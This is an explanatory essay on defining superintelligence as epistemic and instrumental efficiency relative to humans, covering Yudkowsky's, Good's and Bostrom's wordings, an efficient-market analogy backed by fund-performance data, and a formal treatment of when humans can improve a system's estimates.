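# Superintelligence Defined as Epistemic and Instrumental Efficiency Relative to Humans

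## What the definition says, and the wording it competes with

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that far outdoes humans at thinking. Definitions tend to describe the size of the gap, saying that the machine is "much smarter" than people or "greatly exceeds" them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, proposed a definition based on whether humans could still correct the machine's estimates or improve on its strategies. By his definition, a superintelligence has epistemic efficiency, meaning that humans can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong, and instrumental efficiency, meaning that they can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

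The term "efficient" comes from economics and doesn't refer here to saving energy or time. An efficient market's prices may well be wrong, but an outsider can't predict the errors and profit from them. Yudkowsky extended this idea from prices to all kinds of estimates and choices.

### Good's and Bostrom's wordings

The best-known early definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

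That argument works without specifying how large a lead "far" requires, but a particular system is harder to check against Good's sentence because he gives no measure of the lead. He also compares the machine with any one man, which leaves out teams, companies and whole sciences. Taken literally, his "all" is too strong, because some activities have a ceiling that people already reach. For example, two careful players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so no machine can far surpass either of them.

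The philosopher Nick Bostrom weakened "all" to "practically every". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He had used nearly the same definition in a draft of December 1997. In *FAQ*, a post from August 1998, Bostrom (1998) replaced "much smarter" with "greatly outperforms". Most later writers quote the wording from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

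In 1998, Bostrom deliberately left open whether the intellect would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Other terms are vague less deliberately. "Greatly" and "virtually all" have no numbers attached, and "of interest" doesn't specify to whom. Between 1998 and 2014, the human standard also changed from "the best human brains" to "humans", which could mean the average adult, the leading specialist in each field, or everybody working together.

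Wilks (2019), in a critical lecture on the dangers of AI, quotes another version of Bostrom's definition, about intellects that outperform the best current minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and reports that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks also explains that the definition needs some phrase about many domains because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks, from arithmetic to chess, and would otherwise count as superintelligent.

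Usage has not settled since. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he did not think there was one standard definition of superintelligence. He defines it as an AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. He added that the gap he has in mind is larger than the one between Einstein and an average person, and closer to the one between a person and a mouse or an ant.

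### The two halves of Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's alternative dates from about 2015–2016, in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. An agent is efficient relative to you within a domain (a class of problems, such as chess or short-term share prices) if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. A lucky guess that the agent will go wrong does not count against it, because the guess is not systematic.

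If a system is epistemically efficient relative to humans, they cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the exact number, and its estimate will almost certainly be off. But suppose someone claims to know that the estimate will be 10% too high. That person must have some reason for thinking so. If the system can follow the same reasoning, it will already have corrected the estimate, leaving no grounds for the prediction.

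The argument assumes, as Yudkowsky states, that the agent can always learn a model of the world that predicts at least as accurately as the one any human or human institution uses. If people could consider a true hypothesis that the agent could not, they would sometimes predict better than the agent and could foresee its mistakes. Private evidence would have a similar effect. An astronomer with an unpublished measurement of the star might well know that the system's figure is too high, however well the system reasons.

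The other half of the definition concerns choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you within a domain if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of in that domain. Strategies are compared by utility, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent is trying to achieve, or by expected utility when the outcome is uncertain.

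Chess is the simplest example. An amateur watches a strong program give up a bishop for no visible return. He would call this a blunder if an opponent of his own strength had done it. But if the program is efficient relative to him, he should conclude that the sacrifice is better than it looks, or that the quiet move he preferred has a flaw he missed. He should also give up explanations such as "it likes to move its pawns", and explain the move only as the one that gave the best chance of winning.

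Yudkowsky mostly uses instrumental efficiency to reject forecasts. In a stock thought experiment, a "paperclip maximiser" is an AI whose sole aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. Someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and someone else thinks of plan Y, which should yield more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient, Y is strong evidence against the prediction. The AI will not do X unless Y has an unexpected flaw or X will turn out unexpectedly well. But it will not necessarily do Y either, because there may be a plan Z that beats both and that no human has thought of.

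An observer can apply the epistemic half of the definition by checking estimates against the facts, but applying the instrumental half requires knowing the system's goal. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book, that a choice is good or bad only relative to a goal. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, Bob has the opposite tastes, and a pineapple pizza arrives, then Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well. Until somebody states a system's goal, nobody can tell whether a human has found a better strategy for achieving it.

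### Relative to whom, and at what

Both properties describe one agent relative to another. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the same website. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most people who play chess, so when he makes a move that looks bad to them, they do better to look for what they missed. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, because he makes losing moves against it and the program can find better ones.

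Yudkowsky and Soares add that an ordinary player should not expect to find those better moves "unaided". This qualification matters because an amateur with Stockfish on his phone can correct Carlsen. A claim that a system is efficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people the system is being compared with, what tools they may use and how much time they have. It must also specify the domain, since Carlsen's skill at chess is no reason to defer to him about medicine.

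A player who is only moderately better than you is not efficient relative to you either. He will usually win, but now and then he will make a move that you correctly see as a blunder. To be efficient, he must be so much better than you that when you disagree with his move, you doubt your own judgment.

An agent's efficiency can be judged relative to one amateur, the best specialists, or all human institutions together, and in chess alone or in every domain. Widening the comparison in both ways leads to superintelligence. On Arbital, Yudkowsky reserves the unqualified word "efficient" for an agent that is both epistemically and instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity across all domains.

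Bostrom and Yudkowsky both deny that corporations are superintelligences, but for different reasons. Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not intellects, and that they do many things worse than one human brain. For example, you cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Yudkowsky argues that outsiders can see corporations' mistakes. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. Those investors knew a better strategy for the company's own goal, so the company was not instrumentally efficient relative to them.

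### Where "efficient" sits on the scale of ability

Elsewhere on Arbital, Yudkowsky set out a ladder of machine ability, which measures a system against the people who build or operate it.

| Level | What it means | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is weaker overall but has some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
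| Par-human | The AI wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs shortly before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The AI beats people every time | Chess programs by 2006 |
| Efficient | People's advice adds nothing to the AI's performance | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI performs far above the human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | Arithmetic at speed; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
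| Optimal | Nobody could do better, even in principle | Computer checkers in 2007 |

"Efficient" is one level above "superhuman" because a system can win every game against humans and still occasionally make a move that its losing opponent correctly recognizes as a mistake. A human adviser could then improve the system's play. When a system is efficient, the adviser's contribution, or human added value, is zero.

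Yudkowsky points out that the order of the rungs is not fixed. A large lead over humans and an absence of mistakes that humans can see usually go together, but each can occur without the other. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect program is optimal there without being superhuman. It is also efficient, since nobody can suggest a better move. In richer domains, a program may be strongly superhuman but not efficient, because it has odd weak spots where a master can see that its move is wrong.

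### A definition, or a consequence of one

Yudkowsky's encyclopaedia entries link efficiency closely to superintelligence but don't define one as the other. In the entry on efficiency, he writes that an agent efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains is "almost surely superintelligent". In a separate entry on superintelligence, he defines the word by level of ability, as being strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The clause about optimality covers domains such as tic-tac-toe, where humans can already play perfectly. He then makes the reverse inference, that superintelligence in this sense should "almost always imply" epistemic efficiency relative to every human and every human group, and adds that one should suppose instrumental efficiency as well.

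Treating efficiency as the definition goes a step further and drops the hedges. It would also classify some systems differently from Bostrom's wording. A system with an enormous average lead over people in every field, but with a few blunders in each that specialists could predict, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's wording but not by efficiency. A system that left people nothing to correct, but was only slightly better than the best of them, would meet the efficiency definition and might not be "greatly" better, as Bostrom's wording requires.

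In a comment beneath the Arbital entry, one reader argues that the first of these systems cannot exist. The reader assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows of in its own estimates, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own estimates. If humans could predict such an error, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so there would be no such error for humans to predict.

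The reasoning is neat, but it depends almost entirely on the second premise, which includes superiority at one particular task, foreseeing one's own errors, in the meaning of "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, and a system's knowledge of its own blind spots could be one of the exceptions. Anyone who starts from Bostrom's wording therefore has to argue for efficiency separately.

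Another commenter on the same entry doubted that efficiency marks an important threshold. He wrote that it is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none, because a system can be economically valuable or dangerous while people still see some things it misses. According to the reply, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but it is plausible to expect from enough cognitive power, and the concept gives a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will overlook what a human can see.

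### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, calling it "relative efficiency". Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within a domain, if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which her probabilities are mistaken. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if he cannot predict any of the ways in which she is failing to achieve her goals. Her probabilities and her pursuit of her goals may still be imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares also reuse the hydrogen example, this time with advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. It would be odd, they write, to expect the aliens to guess 10% too low because they had overlooked how light hydrogen is.

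The 2025 wording is close to the Arbital one but, read literally, sets a stricter standard for Alice. Bob may notice that her margins of error are always too narrow without knowing whether her next estimate will be too high or too low. She is then efficient relative to him under the Arbital definition, because he cannot predict the direction of her error, but not under the 2025 definition, because he has predicted one of the ways in which she is mistaken. Similarly, a spectator may know that a grandmaster plays worse when short of time but be unable to find a better move for him. The Arbital wording, about directions of error and better strategies, gives the narrower and more definite test.

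*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) defines superintelligence as a mind that is "much more capable than any human" at predicting and steering, on "almost every sort" of problem, a definition that SuperSummary's study guide of the same name quotes from the first chapter. The definition covers only problems that leave room for substantial improvement on human performance, which again excludes tic-tac-toe. Prediction and steering correspond to the two halves of efficiency, but "much more", "any human" and "almost every" are the same kind of wording that Good and Bostrom use. In 2025, Yudkowsky still defined superintelligence by the size of its lead over humans, and he used efficiency to explain how much respect people owe to such a mind's judgment.

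## The analogy with efficient markets, and what market data show

Yudkowsky's main precedent for epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. On Arbital he claims only that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of S&P 500 companies (about 500 of the largest listed American firms) is mistaken. Hardly anyone can repeatedly identify in advance which share prices are too high, though it is easy to say so after a sharp fall.

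### How trading removes a predictable error

The usual explanation is competition. When traders have information suggesting that a share will be worth more than its current price, they buy it. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that they bid the price up until it fully reflects that information. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, which would raise the price and use up the profit to be made from knowing about it.

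Suppose a company will report its earnings tomorrow, and a share will be worth $120 if they are good and $80 if they are bad. Traders think the two are equally likely, so the share trades at $100 (interest and the reward for bearing risk are tiny over one day). This price is certain to be wrong by $20, but nobody knows in which direction, so nobody can expect to profit.

Now one trader counts the lorries leaving the company's factory and concludes that the chance of good earnings is 70%. To her, the share is worth 0.7 × $120 + 0.3 × $80 = $108. She buys at $100, expecting to gain $8 a share. To find more sellers she has to offer more, and at $104 her expected gain is $4 a share. At $108 it is zero, and she stops. A second trader who counts the same lorries an hour later can't profit from the count.

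The new price is still certain to be wrong. It is $12 too low if the earnings are good and $28 too high if they are bad, so the average error is 0.7 × $12 − 0.3 × $28 = $0. Both traders can predict that the price is too low and be right seven times in ten, but they can't profit on average because the rarer error is larger. "Humans cannot predict the direction of the error" in Yudkowsky's definition therefore has to refer to the average error, which counts large errors for more than small ones, since the traders here can guess the sign better than a coin toss.

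Real trading is slower and noisier than this. In *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, Bouchaud (2010), a critic of the hypothesis at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, points out that a trader with superior information will buy in small amounts to avoid revealing what she knows. Other traders can't distinguish her orders from those of someone who knows nothing, so uninformed orders move prices too. Bouchaud reports that sudden price jumps more than eight times the size of the recent average movement occurred about once every day and a half per stock, but news items only once every three days, so most jumps had no news behind them. He doubts that prices track what companies are worth, and is inclined to agree with the economist Fischer Black, who called a market efficient if its prices were right to within a factor of two.

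This criticism does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is weaker than the one Bouchaud attacks. A stock's price may be double what the company is worth even though nobody can predict how the price will move next. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices hypothesis".

### Efficient with respect to what

The economist Eugene Fama gave the efficient-market hypothesis its standard form. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and immediately added that this is too general to test. A test has to specify which information, and what return investors require for holding the share. In simplified notation, let r be the return on a share, r\* the return that investors require for waiting and bearing risk, and Φ a stated body of information. The market is efficient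 with respect to Φ if

E(r − r\* | Φ) = 0.

In words, someone who knows everything in Φ can't expect to earn more than r\* on average.

Fama divided the tests by what information Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so if this form holds, studying price charts doesn't help investors beat the market. The semi-strong form adds all public information, such as earnings announcements. The strong form also includes information that only some people have, such as a director's knowledge of a coming takeover. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. He also wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently make better evaluations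 of information than those reflected in the price. Yudkowsky's definition is similar but concerns a machine instead of a price.

Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the review of 1970, credits Michael Jensen (1978) with a later, "economically more sensible" definition that allows for costs. Prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Burton Malkiel proposed in a 1992 thought experiment that a market is efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to everybody would leave prices unchanged (quoted in Franzoni's 2025 teaching slides).

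Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, relate market efficiency to the forecasting methods people use. They argue that a stable pattern will "self-destruct" once many investors discover it and trade on it. Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, set out the resulting definition, under which a market is efficient if no forecasting model available at the time offers an expected profit after allowing for risk and costs. A new technique may therefore produce a "honeymoon" of profits without refuting the hypothesis. Anyone testing the hypothesis must specify which models were available, how forecasters chose among them, what they knew at the time, how much reward for risk investors require, and what trading cost.

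Kahra and colleagues also tested their own trading rule, which followed price trends in the S&P 500. From the early 1960s until around 1980, it beat simply holding the index, but not afterward. They suggest that other traders may have learned the pattern, or that the market changed in ways their model could not handle.

Each of these definitions corresponds to a different claim about an AI system:

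| Market version | What the outsider may use | Corresponding claim about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | Past prices | Nobody can find a pattern in the system's past errors, such as always being 10% too high, that predicts the next one |
| Semi-strong form | All public information | Nobody can predict the system's errors from information that the system also has |
| Strong form | All information, public or private | Nobody can predict the system's errors from any information at all |
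| Jensen's version | Stated information, after costs | Finding and correcting the system's errors costs people more than it is worth |
| Timmermann and Granger's version | Stated information and the methods of the time, after risk and costs | Nobody can predict the system's errors with present methods, though a new method might |

Whether any system could meet Yudkowsky's definition depends largely on whether people may use private information. The definition places no limit on what the humans know, so read literally it covers private information, as the strong form of market efficiency does. Anyone could then defeat the system by writing down a number and hiding it, because they would know which way the system's guess was wrong, however intelligent the system was. Markets aren't strong-form efficient either. In 1991 Fama reported that company insiders have private information that prices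 don't fully reflect.

Yudkowsky probably has something like the semi-strong form in mind, since the supposed stock-market secret he dismisses out of hand on Arbital uses "public information". On this reading, a fair test first gives the system whatever the human knows. The astronomer, for example, would share her unpublished measurement of the star. If the system immediately corrected its estimate, it had lacked only the information. If she could still improve on the estimate, the system would not be efficient relative to her.

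The strong form is still useful for deciding whether to keep people involved. A doctor who has examined a patient may improve on a program that has only the written notes, even if the program reasons better from them.

Jensen's definition of market efficiency is also easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's definition, because it allows for costs. If trading costs more than 0.1%, a share price that is predictably 0.1% too low still meets Jensen's definition, but an AI system's estimate with the same predictable error fails the epistemic test, because pointing out the error involves no trading cost. Even perfect market data would therefore show only that prices have no predictable errors large enough to exploit profitably.

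### Whether professionals can beat the price

If skilled people could foresee errors in share prices, professional fund managers should be able to. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) of S&P Dow Jones Indices, compares actively managed funds with market indices. Among funds investing in large US companies, 79% did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% did worse in the first half of 2026. S&P sells indices, so it has an interest in this result.

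Managers did even worse over ten years. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* that 87% of equity mutual funds and 80% of institutional accounts, which managers run for large clients, trailed their benchmarks after fees over the decade to December 2025. Fees explain only part of this, since 71% of the mutual funds and 72% of the accounts trailed even before fees. The mutual fund database includes funds that have closed, so failed funds are still counted. Managers of institutional accounts report their own results, which should, if anything, make those results look better.

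Morningstar, a research firm, compares active funds with passive funds that investors can actually buy, which have their own costs. The firm's mid-2026 study covered about 9,200 funds with $29 trillion in assets, according to Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up*. According to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*, 5% of active funds specialising in large, fast-growing US companies survived and beat their passive benchmark over ten years. The figure was 25.5% for funds buying large US companies that looked cheap.

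Managers sometimes do better in less closely followed markets. Ganti and colleagues found that only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if efficiency depends on how many people are competing to find errors. But six months is a short period, and 69% of funds investing in small US companies trailed in the same period, although analysts follow those companies less closely too.

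A few managers could be skilled even if most fail, but those who can foresee errors should do well repeatedly. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* followed the large-company funds that were in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Among funds investing in mid-sized companies, none in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there over the five years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026). Chance alone would keep about one in 256. Neither result suggests lasting skill, but these tests would miss a manager with a small advantage, who would often have one bad year in five.

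Some people probably beat the market repeatedly, and company insiders are the best-documented group. In 1991, Fama described the evidence on professional managers as "murky". Yudkowsky and Soares say friends of theirs made good money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. They accept that the market can be beaten, and claim only that you can't beat it in most stocks most of the time.

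A winning record is weak evidence on its own. If 1,000 traders each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one will do so ten years in a row. *Market Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, therefore states the hypothesis in terms of groups, saying that no group of investors should be able to beat the market consistently with a common strategy. The scorecards can't show how many real exceptions exist, because they cover mutual funds and client accounts. They leave out firms that trade only their own money, which have good reason to keep a successful method secret.

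The same caution applies to someone who claims to have spotted an AI system's mistakes in advance. With enough critics, one will have a good record by chance. A more informative test is to write down the critic's method, give it to several people, and see whether they can improve on the system's answers to new questions.

### Patterns that fade after publication

Researchers have published many "anomalies", company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. Each is a candidate for a predictable error in prices. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 of them and compared the returns from trading on each in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

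Returns fell by 26% in the middle period, when few traders could yet have read the paper. McLean and Pontiff treat this as the most that "data mining" could explain, where researchers try so many patterns that some fit the past by accident. After publication, returns were 58% below their original level. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the anomaly and traded on it. An anomaly that originally earned 10% a year would earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it.

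This is some of the best evidence that trading removes predictable errors, because it shows the process under way. The remaining returns are higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where exploiting an error costs more. An early version of the study, reported in Fortune's *Academics* (2012), covered 82 characteristics and likewise found the steepest decline in large, easily traded shares.

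*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a later paper on Capital Fund Management's website, finds that the fall in risk-adjusted performance grows by about five percentage points with each later year of publication. This could be because investors now react faster, or because later researchers tried more patterns before finding one to publish. The paper does find that signs of such overfitting help predict the decline.

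The anomalies also show that prices can contain predictable errors for years before anyone finds them. By Timmermann and Granger's definition, the market was still efficient during those years, because the method for finding the errors was not yet available. This definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, and an AI version would have the same weakness. If people fail to improve on a system's estimates today, the system may be efficient, or they may not yet have looked in the right way. A claim of efficiency should therefore include a date and an account of how hard people have searched for errors.

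### Longer horizons

Yudkowsky limits his claim to one month, and the evidence for it is much weaker over longer periods. Studies that Fama reviewed in 1991 found that the predictable part of returns accounts for a small share of their variance over a day or a month. Some estimated that this share rises to as much as 40% over two to ten years.

Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers had shown how this could happen. Suppose a share costs 20% more than it is worth, and the gap closes gradually over ten years. The overpricing then reduces the share's return by about 0.15% a month, but share prices commonly move by several percent in a month. Tests on monthly returns would almost certainly miss even such a large error.

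It is hard to establish whether prices behave like this, because sixty years of data contain only twelve separate five-year periods. Fama and Kenneth French studied American shares from 1926 to 1985 and found that good returns over three to five years tended to precede poor ones. When they left out the years up to 1940, the strong pattern disappeared.

Traders who do see a long-lasting error may be unable to profit from it. Kahra and colleagues explain that the price of an overpriced share may rise further before it falls, and a trader who has bet against it may have to close the bet at a loss in the meantime. Market data are therefore most convincing where traders soon learn whether they were right. If a system's forecasts for next week cannot be improved, the data give little reason to assume that the same is true of its forecasts for the next decade.

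### The joint-hypothesis problem

Every test of market efficiency depends on an assumption about r\*, the return that investors require. Before fees, only 38% of bond mutual funds trailed their benchmarks over the decade to December 2025, according to the institutional scorecard by Ganti and colleagues. It is impossible to tell from the returns alone whether the managers of the other funds foresaw errors in bond prices or held riskier bonds than the benchmark contains and earned the usual reward for the extra risk.

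Any test of market efficiency also tests a model of risk, so when the combination is rejected, the test can't show which of the two is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama concluded in 1991 that market efficiency "per se is not testable". The problem is smaller over short periods, because even a required return of 20% a year comes to less than 0.1% a day. Studies of how prices react in the days around an announcement therefore depend less on the model of risk. Fama considered these studies the most direct evidence on efficiency, and found that they mostly supported it.

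For an AI system's estimates, much of the difficulty disappears. A share price combines a forecast with a discount for risk, but an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star contains no such discount. If x is the true value and x̂ the system's estimate, epistemic efficiency requires

E(x − x̂ | Φ) = 0,

and there is no r\* to argue about. An observer needs only the estimates, the true values and the information in Φ.

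The observer must assume that the system is reporting its average expectation. A flood-warning system may be designed to overestimate because an underestimate could lead to deaths. Its figures would then be predictably too high, and lowering them would make the system worse at its job. Still, the designers can usually say what they designed the system to report, whereas nobody can look up what return investors as a whole require.

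The joint-hypothesis problem applies fully to choices, because an observer can't judge a strategy without assuming a goal. If a delivery robot takes a longer route, it may have planned badly, or it may be saving its battery. Someone defending the robot's efficiency can explain away almost any apparent mistake by proposing another goal, much as an economist can explain away a market anomaly by proposing another kind of risk. Claims of instrumental efficiency are therefore testable only when the goal is fixed in advance, as it is in chess.

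### Who pays for the information

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that markets cannot be perfectly efficient when information costs money to gather. If prices already reflected all the information, traders who gathered it would earn nothing from it and would stop. Prices would then no longer reflect it, and gathering it would become profitable again. In their model, the market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, and those traders profit enough from the remaining mispricing to cover the cost of gathering information.

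The trader counting lorries faces this problem. Suppose counting them costs her $50,000. If her buying raises the price steadily from $100 to $108, she pays $104 on average and expects to gain $4 a share, so she must buy at least 12,500 shares to cover her costs. But if other traders guess what she knows from her first order and the price jumps straight to $108, she loses nearly all of the $50,000. Next time she won't count the lorries, and the price will stay at $100.

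This argument does not show that an efficient AI system is impossible. A market needs pricing errors because traders gather information in order to profit from them. An AI system's owner can pay for its data and computing directly, so nobody has to profit from its mistakes.

Two weaker versions of the argument do carry over. Thinking and gathering evidence also use an AI system's resources, and a sensible system will stop when a better estimate no longer justifies using more. Someone who already has the missing fact can then correct the estimate without extra effort. For example, a person sitting by a window knows whether it is raining, while a system without a sensor may have decided not to find out. Under the semi-strong reading, this does not count against the system, but in practice the person can still help.

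In the other version, everyone believes that they can't improve on the system's estimates, so few people spend time checking them or collecting independent evidence. A system that relies on human reports and research might then become less accurate because people trusted it. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders start gathering information again when prices become uninformative, because they can profit from the errors. People who have stopped checking an AI system may have no such incentive to resume.

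### Where the analogy breaks

Markets become efficient because anyone who knows better than the price can trade, which moves the price towards what they know. Users of an AI system can't correct its estimates this directly. A user who notices that a system always underestimates building costs can ignore its figure or complain to the company that made it, but the error will remain until the system corrects it or its makers remove it by retraining.

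A company's policies are in some ways a closer parallel to an AI system than its share price is. On Arbital, Yudkowsky explains that a firm can keep making a mistake many investors recognise because they can't profit by correcting it. Most users of an AI system can't profit by correcting its mistakes either, so the success of markets is not in itself a reason to expect AI systems to be efficient. Yudkowsky argues for that separately, on the grounds that a sufficiently capable mind would notice and remove its own biases. Markets are an example of efficiency, and they show that an estimate can be imperfect and still leave most people with no way to improve it.

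Market efficiency also depends on human ability, because a share price draws on the knowledge of everyone who trades, including the best-informed specialists. A fund manager who fails to beat the price is losing to a combined judgment that she and other experts helped to form. An AI system that was efficient relative to all of humanity would have to match that combined judgment without people to correct it.

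Markets provide no precedent for the instrumental half of the definition, as Yudkowsky says, because prices are estimates, not choices among strategies. His example is the design of a new kind of nuclear power plant, fuelled with thorium and cooled by liquid fluoride salts. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a well-traded market and get a design at least as good as any that a human could propose beforehand. The nearest thing would be a conditional market, in which traders estimate what a company's shares would be worth if it took a particular decision. Such a market could help directors rank plans, but somebody would still have to think of the plans. Yudkowsky also notes that most corporations have not tried conditional markets.

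## Formal theory of estimates and choices that no human can improve

### Epistemic efficiency as an equation

A person who checks a system's estimate has two things to go on: the estimate itself, and whatever else she knows. Arbital defines epistemic efficiency only in words, and the equation E(x − x̂ | Φ) = 0 puts both kinds of information into Φ. A version that keeps them apart is

E[X − a | a, h] = 0.

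Here X is the true value, a is the system's estimate, and h is what the humans know. The system's error is X − a, which is positive when the estimate is too low. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation holds if the errors average out to zero across all the cases in which the system gave the estimate a and the humans knew h. Equivalently, E[X | a, h] = a, so somebody who sees the estimate and makes the best possible use of everything she knows will arrive at the same estimate.

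The average is taken over actual outcomes, not the outcomes people expect. A system may therefore be efficient even if people wrongly believe that it guesses too low. If they raise its estimates, they will make them worse.

The estimate a has to appear after the bar because people can learn from it. Suppose a program forecasts temperatures but doubles every departure from the seasonal norm, forecasting 6 degrees above normal when the evidence supports only 3. Its errors on warm and cold days cancel out, and a person who knows only the date can't predict which way the next forecast will be wrong. Once she sees "6 degrees above normal", she knows it is about 3 degrees too high.

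The equation also leads to a measure of human added value. Let b be the best estimate anyone could make from a and h together, so b = E[X | a, h]. Then

average of (X − a)² = average of (X − b)² + average of (b − a)².

The left side is the system's mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy in which an error of 3 counts nine times as much as an error of 1. The right side contains the mean squared error that remains after the best possible human help and the average squared size of the corrections. These corrections are the human added value, and they are zero only if people never have a good reason to change the system's estimate.

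### How a system can be accurate but not efficient

A system can be much more accurate than a person and still leave her a lot to correct. Suppose X is the difference between a house's price and the local average, in units of $10,000, and X = s1 + s2, where s1 depends on the house's size and location and s2 on its condition inside. The parts are independent and each averages zero. Their variances (average squared sizes) are 9 and 1, so s1 typically changes the price by $30,000 and s2 by $10,000.

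A valuation program has the property records, which give it s1 but not s2. Its best estimate is a = s1, its error is s2, and its mean squared error is 1. A visitor has looked around the house but knows nothing about local prices, so she knows s2 but not s1. Her best estimate on her own is s2, with a mean squared error of 9.

The program's mean squared error is a ninth of the visitor's, yet she can correct the program's error completely. If the program values the house at $40,000 above average and she has seen damp that takes off $15,000, the correct value is $25,000 above average. In the equation, E[X − a | a, h] equals s2, which is zero only when the condition of the house is average.

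The visitor's knowledge of the damp improves the program's estimate by the same amount however large the program's lead over her is. If the variance of s1 were 900 instead of 9, her own guesses would be far worse, but the improvement would be exactly the same.

In this case the program lacks only information. If the visitor typed in her observations and the program used them properly, she would have nothing left to add. The fault would be more serious if the program already had her observations but gave them half the proper weight, so that a = s1 + ½s2. Its mean squared error would be only 0.25, but anyone who had learned of the fault from past valuations could correct the next one by adding the missing half of s2. Giving the program more information would not help.

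In the reverse case, the system knows both parts and the human knows only s1, but s2 is a minor detail with a variance of 0.01. The system is efficient because its estimate is exactly right and nobody can improve it. The human's estimate is still almost as good. Her error is typically 0.1, or $1,000, on prices that typically differ from the average by $30,000.

| Case | Person's mean squared error | System's mean squared error | The two combined | Efficient? |
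|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't know the condition of the house | 9 | 1 | 0 | No |
| The system gives the condition half its proper weight | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| The system knows everything, and the person lacks a minor detail | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

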